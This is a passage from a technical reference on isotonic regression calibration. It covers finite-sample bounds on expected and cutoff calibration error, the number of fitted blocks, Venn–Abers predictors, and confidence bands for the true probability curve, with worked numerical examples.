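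The argument doesn't use probability, so the limit holds for every possible set of 0/1 labels. It also holds for histogram binning and for any other method that gives each group of cases its average label. It fails when labels can take other values. If the label is an amount that always increases with the score, no neighbours are out of order, and the fit contains n different values.

Real fits usually have far fewer blocks than the limit allows. Nyberg and Klami's fit to about 133,000 shop visitors had 45 blocks, while the limit was about 2,300. Meyer and Woodroofe showed in 2000 that the expected number of blocks is at most of order n^(1/3) when the true curve never decreases and the labels have normally distributed noise. Rossellini and colleagues think, based on their simulations, that the same order applies to 0/1 labels. For the shop data, n^(1/3) is 51.

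### One bound for all intervals

The blocks depend on the labels, so the 2026 proof bounds the sampling error for every interval of scores simultaneously. The bound therefore holds for whichever intervals become blocks.

Let P(A) be the share of new cases with scores in the interval A. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of calibration cases in A differs from P(A) by at most

√( (P(A) + 2/n) · 4 ln(en/δ) / n ) + ( 2 ln(en/δ)/3 + 2 ) / n

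for every interval A. The same bound applies to the share of cases that are positive and have scores in A.

The proof reduces the infinitely many possible intervals to a finite number. Each score is represented by its position in the population, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, with a grid at 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. The n(n + 1)/2 intervals with both ends on the grid are fixed in advance, so an ordinary inequality for independent draws applies to each, and a union bound extends it to all of them at once. Moving the ends of any other interval to grid points changes its share of the population by at most 2/n.

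For 1,000 cases the grid has 500,500 intervals. The labels determine the blocks, so the proof uses a union bound over all of these intervals. The failure probability enters the formula only through a logarithm, so with δ = 0.05, covering all the intervals instead of a single one roughly doubles the main term.

For a single interval, the proof uses Bernstein's inequality, which is tighter than Hoeffding's for rare events and puts P(A) under the square root. If one interval contains half of the population and another contains 1%, the main term for the smaller interval is about a seventh as large. Multiplying the Cutoff Calibration Error by k does not account for this difference, because it uses the worst interval's error for every block.

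### Adding up the blocks

As before, the ECE is the sum of Pⱼ|vⱼ − μⱼ| over the blocks, each block's share of new cases times the gap between its fitted probability and its true rate. Let Cⱼ be the block's share of the calibration cases. Then

Pⱼ|vⱼ − μⱼ| ≤ |Cⱼ − Pⱼ| + |Cⱼvⱼ − Pⱼμⱼ|.

The first term on the right is the sampling error in the share of cases in the block. The second is the sampling error in the share of cases that are in the block and positive. The bound for all intervals applies to both.

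This step makes the bound looser. Suppose a block contains 100 of 1,000 calibration cases, 30 of them positive, while 11% of the population belongs in the block and 3.6% belongs there and is positive. The block adds |0.11 × 0.3 − 0.036| = 0.003 to the ECE, but the right side of the inequality is 0.01 + 0.006 = 0.016. The proof adds the two errors, although they partly cancel in the fitted share because a calibration set with too few cases in a block tends to have too few positives there as well.

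The main terms for the k blocks are proportional to √P₁, √P₂ and so on. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

√P₁ + √P₂ + … + √Pₖ ≤ √k,

because the shares add up to 1. The sum is largest when all blocks have the same share, 1/k, and then it equals k × √(1/k) = √k. With 100 blocks, the main terms therefore add up to at most 10 times the term for the whole population, and not 100 times. Including the smaller terms, Rossellini and colleagues obtain, with probability at least 1 − δ,

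ECE ≤ 2√( 12k · ln(2en/δ) / n ) + 4k( ln(2en/δ)/3 + 2 ) / n.

When k takes its largest possible value, about 0.88n^(2/3), the first term is of order √(n^(2/3) · ln n / n) = n^(−1/6) · √(ln n). The second is of order n^(−1/3) · ln n, which shrinks faster. The ECE is therefore at most of order n^(−1/6) · √(ln n), whatever the distribution.

The inequality also holds with the actual number of blocks in the fit, k, which a user can count after fitting the map, because the bound on sampling error covers every interval at once. The worst-case count is necessary only to state a guarantee before seeing the data. If k is of order n^(1/3), as the simulations suggest, the bound is of order n^(−1/3) · √(ln n), almost the rate that van der Laan and colleagues obtained from bounded variation.

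So the theorem's slow rate comes from label sequences like the one for 18 cases. Rossellini and colleagues believe that their theorem is loose for independent draws, and expect a rate of n^(−1/3) when the true curve never decreases. Nobody has proved a faster distribution-free rate for the ECE or shown that n^(−1/6) is the best possible. Rossellini and colleagues add that their approach may be tight under *exchangeability*, a weaker assumption than independence that requires only that every order of the cases is equally likely. For example, if the calibration set is an entire small population in random order, the extreme sequence can occur every time.

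### Where the ECE theorem applies

The theorem requires 0/1 labels, because the count of fractions depends on them. For labels such as the share of a loan that was repaid, the bound on the Cutoff Calibration Error still holds, but the number of blocks can equal n, which makes the ECE bound useless.

The classifier must also reduce each case to a single score. Some versions of isotonic regression use several inputs and require that if one case is at least as high as another on every input, its probability is at least as high too. The groups that share a probability can then have irregular, staircase-like edges. The bound for intervals does not cover such shapes, and a bound for all of them at once would have to allow for many more possibilities. Rossellini and colleagues note that their approach extends to *unimodal regression*, which fits a curve that rises and then falls, so each probability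 belongs to at most two intervals of scores.

The theorem assumes that every new score receives the value of a whole block, such as the nearest one. scikit-learn instead interpolates between blocks, so the theorem as stated does not cover its maps. The rate of n^(−1/6) · √(ln n) still holds with interpolation. The gap between two neighbouring blocks contains no calibration cases, so the bound for all intervals limits its share of new cases to order (ln n)/n. Even if every probability issued in the gaps were completely wrong, the gaps together would add at most order n^(−1/3) · ln n to the ECE, which shrinks faster than the main term.

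The independence assumption is harder to drop. If a hospital's calibration set contains ten visits by each of 100 patients, labels from the same patient tend to agree, so the 1,000 visits carry less information than visits by 1,000 different patients would. Bernstein's inequality then understates the sampling error. The theorem also doesn't cover new cases from a different hospital, where the true rate at each score may differ. It treats the classifier as fixed, so the calibration cases can't be used to train it or to choose it from several candidates.

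## How many labelled examples do these bounds require?

At ordinary sample sizes, the distribution-free bound on the ECE is far above 1, so it is uninformative, because the ECE can never exceed 1. The bound on the Cutoff Calibration Error becomes informative at much smaller sample sizes. The numerical values in this section are this reference's own calculations from the published formulas, all at 90% confidence (δ = 0.1).

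### The ECE bound with the most blocks possible

The 2026 bound by Rossellini and colleagues is

ECE ≤ 2 [ √(12kL/n) + 2k(L/3 + 2)/n ], with L = ln(2en/δ),

where k is the number of blocks. Before seeing the data, a user has to assume the largest possible k, which is 89 for 1,000 cases with 0/1 labels. The calculation is then:

- L = ln(2 × 2.718 × 1,000 / 0.1) = 10.9
- √(12 × 89 × 10.9 / 1,000) = 3.41
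- 2 × 89 × (10.9/3 + 2) / 1,000 = 1.00
- bound = 2 × (3.41 + 1.00) = 8.8

The bound falls only slowly as the number of cases grows. It is still 3.0 with a million cases, drops below 1 at about 1.5 billion, and reaches 0.1 at about 5 × 10¹⁵. Accepting a lower confidence level hardly helps, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. At 50% confidence, the bound for 1,000 cases is 8.1.

Some of the excess comes from rounding in the proof. Adding up the blocks produces a factor of 1 + 2k/n under the square root, and the proof replaces it with 3, the most it could be if every case had its own block. With 0/1 labels the factor is at most 1.18 for 1,000 cases and 1.02 for a million. Keeping it, and undoing a smaller rounding in the second term, gives

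ECE ≤ 2 [ √(4k(1 + 2k/n)L/n) + k(2L/3 + 2)/n ].

This version of the bound is 5.9 for 1,000 cases and 1.8 for a million. It drops below 1 at about 48 million cases instead of 1.5 billion, but few calibration sets have even 48 million.

### Using the number of blocks in the actual fit

The inequality also holds with the actual number of blocks in the fit. Suppose a fit to a million cases has 100 blocks. Then L = 17.8, the square root is √(12 × 100 × 17.8 / 1,000,000) = 0.146, and the second term is 0.002. The bound is 2 × (0.146 + 0.002) = 0.30, a tenth of the worst-case value.

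| Cases | Blocks | Published bound | Without the rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 133,000 | 45 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 8,800 (the maximum) | 3.0 | 1.8 |

To get a published bound of 0.1 from a million cases, the fit could have at most 11 blocks, or 34 without the rounding.

The second row, Nyberg and Klami's fit to online shop visitors, shows that the bounds are also loose when positives are rare. Only 4.8% of those visitors bought something, and the fitted probabilities also average about 4.8%. The gap between two non-negative numbers is at most their sum, so the ECE can't be much above 0.096. This limit is lower than the bound from either version of the theorem. Those bounds are higher because the proof allows the share of positives in a block to vary as much as the share of all cases in it, although the share of positives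 varies much less when positives are rare.

### The Cutoff bound, and binning for comparison

For the Cutoff Calibration Error, the 2025 formula by Rossellini and colleagues gives

(30 + 2√(2 ln 20)) / √n = 34.9/√n.

This bound falls below 1 at about 1,220 cases and below 0.1 at about 122,000. The constant 30 makes up most of the numerator, so changing the confidence level matters little here too. With 0/1 labels, the shorter argument from the previous section, based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, gives a bound of 4√(ln 40 / (2n)) ≈ 5.4/√n, which reaches 0.1 at about 3,000 cases.

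For comparison, Gupta and Ramdas proved a tolerance of √(ln(2B/α) / (2(n/B − 1))) for histogram binning with n cases in B equal bins, where n/B is rounded down. With 1,000 cases, ten bins and α = 0.1, the tolerance is √(5.30/198) = 0.16.

| Cases | Isotonic: ECE, most blocks possible | Isotonic: Cutoff, published | Isotonic: Cutoff, DKW | Binning: every value, 10 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
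| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.35 | 0.054 | 0.051 |
| 100,000 | 4.3 | 0.11 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 0.035 | 0.0054 | 0.0051 |

The values in the last two columns are almost equal, but they bound very different kinds of error. With 1,000 cases, the binning guarantee puts each of the ten issued probabilities within 0.16 of its true rate. A Cutoff Calibration Error of 0.17 allows an average error of up to 0.34 over an interval that contains half of the cases, and it doesn't limit the error over an interval that contains a tenth of them.

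The Cutoff guarantee is more useful than this suggests for someone who only needs to decide whether to move a decision threshold. With 10,000 cases and the DKW version, no order-preserving change to the issued probabilities could reduce the average loss by more than 0.054, where a false alarm has a loss of τ and a miss has a loss of 1 − τ. At τ = 0.5, this is about a tenth of the largest possible loss per case, which is 0.5. When τ is 0.05 and positives are rare, the guarantee is worthless, because 0.054 is more than the average loss if every case were a false alarm.

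A bound in the ECE column would be the most informative of the three for isotonic regression, because it would cover every reinterpretation of the probabilities, including those that don't preserve their order. Binning already has such a bound, since its tolerance for every value also limits its ECE. With 10,000 cases, ten bins therefore guarantee an ECE of at most 0.051, while isotonic regression has no proven limit. However, the binned map can output only ten different probabilities.

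### A loose bound is not a large error

A bound of 8.8 means only that this proof can't rule out poor calibration by isotonic regression with 1,000 cases. In the coin-flip example, where the scores carry no information, a fit to 1,000 cases has about seven blocks on average, for which the published bound is 2.1. The actual ECE averages 0.025, about 80 times less.

An even simpler case is a fit with a single block, which gives everyone the observed base rate. With 1,000 cases, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that this rate is within 0.039 of the truth, while the ECE bound with k = 1 is 0.75. Both bounds apply to the same estimate from the same data, so they differ only because of how they are proved. The ECE proof has to cover every interval of scores, because any of them could become a block depending on the labels, and it adds two sampling errors together even though they partly cancel.

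For histogram binning, the number of labelled examples required for the same marginal guarantee fell by a factor of almost twelve between the 2020 proof by Gupta and colleagues and the 2021 proof by Gupta and Ramdas. The later method no longer splits the calibration set, which halved the number needed in practice, but most of the reduction came from a tighter proof.

### How many blocks should one expect?

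Rossellini and colleagues think their ECE bound is loose, partly because they expect independent draws to produce at most on the order of n^(1/3) blocks. Nobody has proved this limit for 0/1 labels.

Allen and colleagues cite a result as covering 0/1 labels, but it concerns a different problem. In that result, Groeneboom (2010), in *Vertices of the least concave majorant of Brownian motion with parabolic drift*, studies the Grenander estimator, which estimates a decreasing probability density. It takes the slopes of a string pulled tight over the graph of the cumulative distribution, much as isotonic regression takes the slopes of a string pulled tight under the cumulative counts. For a density f that meets some smoothness conditions, the expected number of steps is about

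2.11 · n^(1/3) · ∫ ( f′(x)² / (4f(x)) )^(1/3) dx.

Groeneboom only sketches the proof but also checks the formula by simulation. For a density that falls linearly to zero, the formula predicts 25.1 steps with 1,000 cases. Across 1,000 simulated samples, the average was 25.0 steps, with a standard deviation of about 3.5.

The formula suggests what the constant might be for calibration. The f(x) in its denominator comes from sampling noise. For 0/1 labels with a true rate g(x), the corresponding noise is g(x)(1 − g(x)), where x is now a score's rank, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the true rate rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, substituting this for f(x) gives about 2.7n^(1/3) blocks. That is 27 blocks for 1,000 cases, compared with a maximum of 89, and 270 for a million, compared with 8,800. This is an analogy, not a theorem, but if it is right, the published ECE bound for a million cases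 would typically be about 0.49, or 0.28 without the rounding. The bound would then be informative for large calibration sets but still useless for 1,000 cases, where 27 blocks give 4.4.

Allen and colleagues prove a bound for a related method that also depends on the block count. The method fits isotonic regression twice, once with the new case labelled 0 and once with it labelled 1. On average, the two resulting probabilities differ by at most 14n^(−1/6), which is below 1 only when n exceeds about 7.5 million. The proof uses the older limit of 3n^(2/3) blocks, and they note that a count of order n^(1/3) would improve the rate to n^(−1/3).

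### How fast does the error really shrink?

Rossellini and colleagues expect the ECE to shrink at the same rate, n^(−1/3), when the true curve never decreases. This rate is consistent with the expected number of blocks. If n cases form about n^(1/3) blocks, a typical block has about n^(2/3) cases, and the share of positives among that many cases has a sampling error of order n^(−1/3).

This rate has been proved for non-decreasing curves. Such a curve rises by at most 1, so it has bounded variation and the theorem of van der Laan and colleagues covers it, though only asymptotically. A later paper, *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* (2026), gives a finite-sample version for a model that answers many yes/no questions, each with only a few labels. If all the questions share the same non-decreasing map from scores to probabilities, an isotonic fit to all N labels together has an average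 squared error of order N^(−2/3), and in the worst case no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. The square root of this error bounds the ECE, so the ECE is at most of order N^(−1/3).

That result holds up to a universal constant, a factor that is the same for every distribution the theorem covers. Without the constant's value, we can't turn the rate into a numerical limit on the ECE for 1,000 cases. If the constant were 1, the ECE would be at most 0.1 with 1,000 cases and 0.01 with a million. The theorem doesn't apply when the true rate falls anywhere as the score rises, so the distribution-free rate is still n^(−1/6) · √(ln n).

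Rossellini and colleagues have another reason to suspect their proof, because it can give a useless bound when labels take values between 0 and 1. Suppose the label always equals the score, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 1,000 cases the fit has 1,000 blocks, and the formula gives a bound far above 1. But each new case receives the label of its nearest neighbour, and the ECE is below 0.001. The number of blocks is therefore a poor measure of the error here, and may be for 0/1 labels too.

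According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), the best possible method needs on the order of 1/ε² cases, ignoring logarithmic factors, to bring the ECE down to ε. The proven rate for isotonic regression corresponds to 1/ε⁶, and the expected one to 1/ε³. Halving the ECE would thus take 4 times as many cases at the best possible rate, 64 times as many at the proven rate and 8 times as many at the expected rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to isotonic regression, because always predicting the observed base rate also achieves 1/ε², without distinguishing between any two cases. But the same paper reports that 1/ε³ cases are enough even for *multicalibration*, which requires calibration within each of many groups as well as overall.

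## Which changes to the method give stronger guarantees?

Isotonic regression cannot guarantee that every probability it outputs is accurate, because it uses the same labels to choose the blocks and to estimate their values, and because some blocks contain very few cases. Analysts can avoid the first problem by estimating the values from labels that were not used to choose the blocks, and the second by merging small blocks. Venn–Abers predictors instead report two probabilities for each case, one of which is perfectly calibrated.

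### Keeping the blocks and replacing their values

The first repair is to split the calibration set in two, fit isotonic regression to one part, and keep only the block boundaries. Each block then gets the share of positives among the cases from the other part that fall in it. The blocks are fixed bins for those fresh cases, so the every-value guarantee for histogram binning applies, with a tolerance for each block that depends on its number of fresh cases. Fresh labels remove the bias in small blocks, but the estimates there are still noisy. With ten blocks and α = 0.1, the tolerance is 0.12 for a block with 200 fresh cases and 0.51 for a block with ten.

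The new values may also be out of order. If two neighbouring blocks have true rates of 0.50 and 0.55 and 50 fresh cases each, the lower block gets the higher value about 27% of the time. Running the PAV algorithm again restores the order. It may merge any run of neighbouring blocks, so with ten blocks the union bound has to cover all 55 possible runs instead of only the ten single blocks. This increases the tolerance for a given number of cases by only 15%.

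The main drawback is the need for more labelled data. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* mentions avoiding this by taking the blocks from an isotonic fit to the classifier's training data and using the whole calibration set for the values. The guarantee still holds because it doesn't depend on where the block boundaries came from. But the boundaries may be poor, since a classifier's scores on its own training examples are distorted. The paper also objects that such blocks do not adapt to the calibration data.

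### Merging small blocks

Nyberg and Klami, who found blocks of two visitors in their shop data, proposed a second fix. The user sets a maximum width for each block's 95% credible interval. Starting from the isotonic fit, the algorithm merges the block with the widest interval with its left or right neighbour, whichever leaves the higher AUROC, and repeats this until every interval is narrow enough. Merging neighbours keeps the values in order.

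In the ten-case example, the block with one positive out of two has the widest interval. Merging it with the block below gives 2/5 and an AUROC of 0.88, while merging it with the block above gives 4/5 and 0.84. The algorithm merges it with the block below because that gives the higher AUROC.

Nyberg and Klami recommend a maximum width between 0.1 and 0.2 for many problems. For a width of 0.1, a block needs roughly 380 cases if half of them are positive, but only about 80 if 5% are. They have no proof that the greedy choices are optimal, but in their experiments the AUROC of the merged maps was always within 0.01% of the isotonic fit's, which is the highest that any non-decreasing map can reach on the calibration data.

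They describe the result as a probabilistic guarantee for future cases, which is too strong, because the credible intervals still don't allow for the use of the same labels to choose the blocks. A proper guarantee is possible, at a price, if every block contains at least b calibration cases. Gupta and Ramdas's argument for histogram binning without a data split works for any one pair of block edges, and a union bound over every possible pair covers whichever blocks the labels choose. If no scores are tied and a new score between two blocks takes the value of the lower one, every issued probability is within

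√( ln((n + 1)(n + 2)/α) / (2(b − 1)) ) + 1/b

of its true rate, with probability at least 1 − α. For 10,000 cases, blocks of at least 1,000 and α = 0.1, this is 0.10. Histogram binning with ten bins of 1,000 has a tolerance of 0.05, so letting the labels choose the blocks doubles it. Splitting the data does better here: ten blocks with 500 fresh cases each have a tolerance of 0.07.

Merging also lowers the bound on the ECE that Rossellini and colleagues proved in 2026, which still holds after blocks are merged. Merging the shop data's 45 blocks into ten would reduce the bound from 0.52 to 0.24.

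A simpler change, which Vovk and colleagues report as a reviewer's suggestion, is to add two invented cases to the calibration set: a negative that scores above every real case and a positive that scores below every real case. In the ten-case example, the fitted probabilities become 1/3 for cases 1 to 5, 1/2 for cases 6 and 7, and 3/4 for cases 8 to 10. No fitted probability can now be 0 or 1, so the log loss stays finite. The two cases change the net error over any interval of the calibration set by at most 1/n, which hardly affects the bound on the Cutoff Calibration Error. But they don't give an every-value guarantee, because the fitted probability for a small block at the end can still be far from the block's true rate.

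### Two fits instead of one

*Venn-Abers Predictors* (Vovk and Petej, 2012) introduced a type of Venn predictor that shows how much each prediction depends on a single label. The method adds the new case to the calibration set with the label 0, fits isotonic regression, and takes the fitted probability for that case as p₀. It then repeats the fit with the label 1 to get p₁. The prediction is the pair (p₀, p₁).

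Suppose a new case in the ten-case example has a score of 0.85, between case 9 and case 10. Plain isotonic regression gives it a probability of 1. If its label is 0, PAV merges it with the two positives before it, cases 8 and 9, so p₀ = 2/3. If its label is 1, no merging is needed and p₁ = 1. The table also shows the pairs for other scores, and its last column gives a single probability computed from each pair by a formula explained below.

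| New score | Plain isotonic (nearest block) | p₀ | p₁ | p₁ − p₀ | Merged value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.45 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 0.97 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The gap is widest at 0.70, just above case 7, which is negative, and just below the run of positives. A negative there would join cases 6 and 7 and lower their average to 1/3, while a positive would extend the run of positives.

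### Why one of the two numbers is perfectly calibrated

Let P be the number in the pair that matches the true label, so P = p₁ if the new case is positive and P = p₀ if it is negative. Vovk and Petej proved that

E[Y | P] = P

exactly, for every n and every distribution. The proof needs only two facts, that isotonic regression has no calibration error on the data it is fitted to and that the new case is an independent draw from the same source as the calibration cases.

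1. Add the new case to the calibration set with its true label and fit isotonic regression to all n + 1 cases. The new case's fitted probability is P.
2. Because the in-sample error is zero, a share p of the cases with fitted probability p are positive.
3. Now suppose someone knows the n + 1 cases and their labels but not which of them is the new one. Each is equally likely to be the new case.
4. If this person learns only that the new case has fitted probability p, it is equally likely to be any of the cases with that value, and a share p of them are positive. So the chance that the new case is positive is p.
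5. This is true for every possible collection of n + 1 cases, so it is also true on average over all of them.

If the case with score 0.85 is negative, the eleven cases include a block of three with a fitted probability of 2/3. Someone who knows only that the new case is one of these three should give it a 2/3 chance of being positive, because two of the three are positive.

The third step assumes only exchangeability, not full independence. The proof doesn't assume that the true rate rises with the score. It also holds even though the blocks depend on the labels, because the new case's label affects the blocks in the same way as all the others.

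P always lies between p₀ and p₁, and its average is the base rate, so the base rate lies between the average of p₀ and the average of p₁ over calibration sets and new cases. These bounds don't involve the unknown label. Vovk and Petej also proved a converse: under mild conditions, if a method's set of predictions always contains a perfectly calibrated one, that set must contain the output of a Venn predictor.

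### What the guarantee leaves open

Nobody knows in advance which of the two numbers is P, because that depends on the label being predicted. The guarantee is therefore weaker than "perfectly calibrated" suggests.

One of the two probabilities can be perfectly calibrated even when the true rate doesn't lie between them. For example, if k of n calibration cases are positive, a method that ignores the scores gives the pair k/(n + 1) and (k + 1)/(n + 1). The same proof shows that P, the one that counts the new case's actual label, is perfectly calibrated. If the labels are 1,000 fair coin flips, the two numbers differ by only 0.001, and the true rate of 1/2 lies between them only if exactly 500 flips are heads, which has a probability of 2.5%. Otherwise, both numbers are too high or both are too low. P is still calibrated because it is slightly higher when the new flip is heads, by just enough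 to make the probability of heads given P equal to P.

*Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* points out that its calibrated prediction can have a smaller squared error than the true conditional mean, because the prediction has access to the outcome. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* describes the extreme case, in which every example has its own bin. The pair of predictions is then always 0 and 1, and the perfectly calibrated one is the label itself, so the pair is valid but gives the user no information.

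The range from p₀ to p₁ is not a confidence interval for the true rate. In a block with 50 positives out of 100, adding one negative or one positive case gives 50/101 or 51/101 if the block's boundaries stay the same, a gap of about 0.01. The 95% credible interval for the same block runs from 0.40 to 0.60. In general, for a block of n cases, the gap shrinks as 1/n, but the sampling error shrinks only as 1/√n.

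The pair (p₀, p₁) doesn't remove the bias at the ends either. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, so the true probability is always 1/2, and a new case scores higher than all 1,000 calibration cases. Then p₁ is 1, and p₀ is above 1/2 whenever, for some k, the k highest-scoring calibration cases include at least two more positives than negatives. Both numbers are therefore too high in about 95% of calibration sets. The guarantee still holds because it is an average over all new cases, and only one in 1,001 scores this high.

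The Venn–Abers guarantee is also marginal, so it does not promise that a user's own calibration set will give good predictions.

### From two numbers to one

Most decisions need a single probability. Vovk and Petej choose the p that limits the worst extra loss from not knowing which number to use. Under log loss, using p instead of p₀ costs an extra ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p)) if the case is negative, and using p instead of p₁ costs an extra ln(p₁/p) if it is positive. The first increases with p and the second decreases, so the worst case is least bad where they are equal:

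p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

For the score of 0.85 this is 1/(1/3 + 1) = 0.75, and the extra loss is ln(4/3) = 0.29 whichever label is true. The same reasoning for the Brier score gives the midpoint of the pair, moved towards 1/2 by an amount that grows with the gap:

p = m + (p₁ − p₀)(1/2 − m), where m = (p₀ + p₁)/2.

In the example this is 0.72.

The merged value is never 0 or 1. According to Vovk and colleagues, the log-loss formula gives a value between 1/(k₋ + 2) and 1 − 1/(k₊ + 2), where k₊ and k₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives in the calibration set. With 1,000 calibration cases, the log loss on any new case is therefore at most ln 1,002, or about 6.9. Platt scaling has the same limits when it uses the adjusted labels that Platt recommended.

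However, the merged value does not inherit the guarantee. The theorem implies only that it lies within p₁ − p₀ of a perfectly calibrated number. The bound that Allen and colleagues proved for the average gap does not help at ordinary sample sizes, so a user has to examine the actual gaps. Vovk and Petej introduced the formulas to compare their method with others, and they generally advise against replacing the pair with a merged value, because the gap contains information about the uncertainty.

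### Faster versions

The original method retrains the classifier for every new case, once with each possible label. This treats the new case exactly like the others, as the proof requires, but predicting 10,000 cases means training 20,000 classifiers. Vovk and Petej therefore also tried a simplified version that trains the classifier once and uses the same examples for training and calibration.

The simplified version has no guarantee, and it fails in the following example. There are two equally common kinds of cases, one positive 1/3 of the time and the other 2/3 of the time. The classifier has memorized its training examples, which are also the calibration set. It scores those of the first kind 0, those of the second kind 1, and every case it hasn't seen 2. A new case therefore always scores above the whole calibration set, and its two predicted probabilities are close to 2/3 and 1. Under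 the guarantee, the base rate would lie between the average lower probability and the average upper one, but only half of new cases are positive, which is below both averages.

The *inductive* version, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses a separate calibration set, as ordinary isotonic calibration does. The classifier is fixed before the calibration cases arrive, so the proof works without retraining. The pair of fitted values depends only on where the new score falls among the calibration scores, so a program can compute all the pairs in advance instead of running two isotonic fits for each new case, which would be slow. With ten distinct calibration scores, a new score can fall in one of eleven gaps or tie with one of the ten scores, which gives 21 pairs to compute.

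To compute the values of p₁, the program places a positive case below all the others on the graph of cumulative counts and finds the tight string under the points. It then moves this case up one place at a time. Each move swaps two neighbouring steps on the graph and changes only one point, so the program can update the string instead of starting again. Once the scores are sorted, the total work for all positions is proportional to n. Looking up a new case requires a binary search, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million calibration scores.

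The *cross* version avoids setting aside a calibration set. It divides all the labelled examples into K parts, often five. For each part, it trains a classifier on the others and uses that part for calibration, which gives K pairs for a new case. With G standing for the geometric mean over the K pairs, the merged probability is

p = G(p₁) / ( G(1 − p₀) + G(p₁) ).

The pairs (2/3, 1) and (1/2, 0.8), for example, combine to give 0.69. Every example is used for both training and calibration, but never for the same classifier. Each of the K pairs contains a perfectly calibrated number, but no theorem guarantees that the combined value is calibrated. Vovk and colleagues use experiments to support their claim that the cross version is well calibrated.

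### Other methods and other outcomes

The proof relies only on isotonic regression's zero in-sample error, so it extends to any method that gives groups of cases their average label. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* makes this extension for many kinds of prediction, each with its own loss function. The guarantee holds whichever method is used, but the choice affects how useful the set of predictions is. Putting all cases in one bin gives a narrow set that is uninformative about the individual case, while giving each case its own bin produces the full range from 0 to 1. The paper recommends isotonic regression or carefully tuned bins. It also proves that, under the bounded-variation condition, the fit with either label has a root-mean-square calibration error of order n^(−1/3), the same as plain isotonic regression.

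When the outcome is an amount, such as a medical bill, the method has to consider every possible value for the new case, not just 0 and 1. Raising one label never lowers an isotonic fit, so the smallest and largest possible outcomes give the ends of the range of predictions. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies this to regression and notes that the range widens when isotonic regression overfits. Its formula for a single prediction resembles Vovk and Petej's for the Brier score, but moves the midpoint of the range towards the average outcome instead of 1/2.

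Outcomes without an upper limit require an extra step, because an arbitrarily large label for the new case makes its fitted value arbitrarily large too. *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors* (Petej and Vovk, 2026) and *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* both solve this with *conformal prediction*, which produces a set of outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The second paper fits isotonic regression twice, labelling the new case first with the lowest outcome in this set and then with the highest. The range between the two fitted values contains a perfectly calibrated prediction with probability at least 95%. This guarantee requires only that the cases are exchangeable and the outcome has a finite mean. With 0/1 labels and a set that always contains both, the method reduces to Venn–Abers.

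In an application to 678,013 French motor insurance policies, the guarantee held at the 95% level, but the calibrated ranges showed no uncertainty. More than 95% of the policies had no claims, so a set containing only "no claims" was already right often enough. Every conformal set was empty or contained a single number of claims, and the calibrated ranges collapsed in the same way. At the 99% level, the ranges did show uncertainty, and they were much wider where there were few policies.

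The paper also proves that the average width shrinks to zero, assuming that the number of blocks grows no faster than about n^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors. For a single prediction, it suggests using the plain isotonic fit, or the nearer end of the range if the fit lies outside it. It calls this and the alternatives largely heuristic, and reports that they were unreliable in places on the insurance data.

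Allen and colleagues extend the idea from single numbers to whole probability distributions, such as a forecast for tomorrow's temperature. If a method is calibrated on the data it was fitted to, refitting it with each possible outcome for the new case produces a band of distributions that contains a calibrated one. For isotonic regression with yes-or-no labels, this band is the Venn–Abers pair.

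They propose using the width of the band to measure *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from having too little data rather than from the randomness of the event itself. The plain isotonic prediction always lies inside the band, so a forecaster can report it together with the width. They suggest calling the uncertainty low if the width is below 0.25, medium if it is between 0.25 and 0.5, and high if it is above 0.5. By this rule, the new case at 0.70 in the ten-case example has high uncertainty, and the one at 0.85 has medium uncertainty.

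The width is useful for finding cases with few similar calibration examples, but these labels understate the uncertainty for yes-or-no outcomes. A block with two positives out of four gives a width of 1/5 if the new case leaves its boundaries unchanged. That counts as low uncertainty, although the 95% credible interval for the block runs from 0.15 to 0.85.

### Confidence bands for the true curve

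A user who wants a range that contains the true rate needs a confidence band. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) constructs one that contains the true rate at every score simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − α, at any sample size. This guarantee holds for any distribution of scores, provided the labels are independent and the true rate never falls as the score rises.

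That second assumption makes the band possible. In any run of neighbouring cases, every case has a true rate at least as high as the first one's. If the run contains few positives, the rate must therefore be low at its first score and at every lower score. Similarly, if the run contains many positives, the rate must be high at its last score and at every higher score. Dimitriadis and colleagues compute these limits for every possible run with the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities, and keep the tightest limits at each score.

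With N different scores there are N(N + 1)/2 runs and two limits for each, so each limit may fail with probability at most α/(N² + N). For 5,000 cases and α = 0.1, that probability is 4 in a billion. If 500 of the 1,000 cases in a run are positive, the true rate at the run's first score is at most 59%, and if only ten are positive, it is at most 4.1%. The band is much narrower for rare events because their counts vary less. Dimitriadis and colleagues say that usefully narrow bands need at least 5,000 cases.

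The band also gives limits for the blocks of an isotonic fit. The true rate in a block can't be below the band's lower limit at the block's first score or above its upper limit at the last. These limits hold even though the block was chosen using the labels, because the band covers all scores simultaneously. The limits are wide where the fit is least reliable. If the ten highest-scoring cases out of 5,000 are all positive, plain isotonic regression predicts a probability of 1 for them, but those ten cases alone show only that the true rate at the top is at least 14%.

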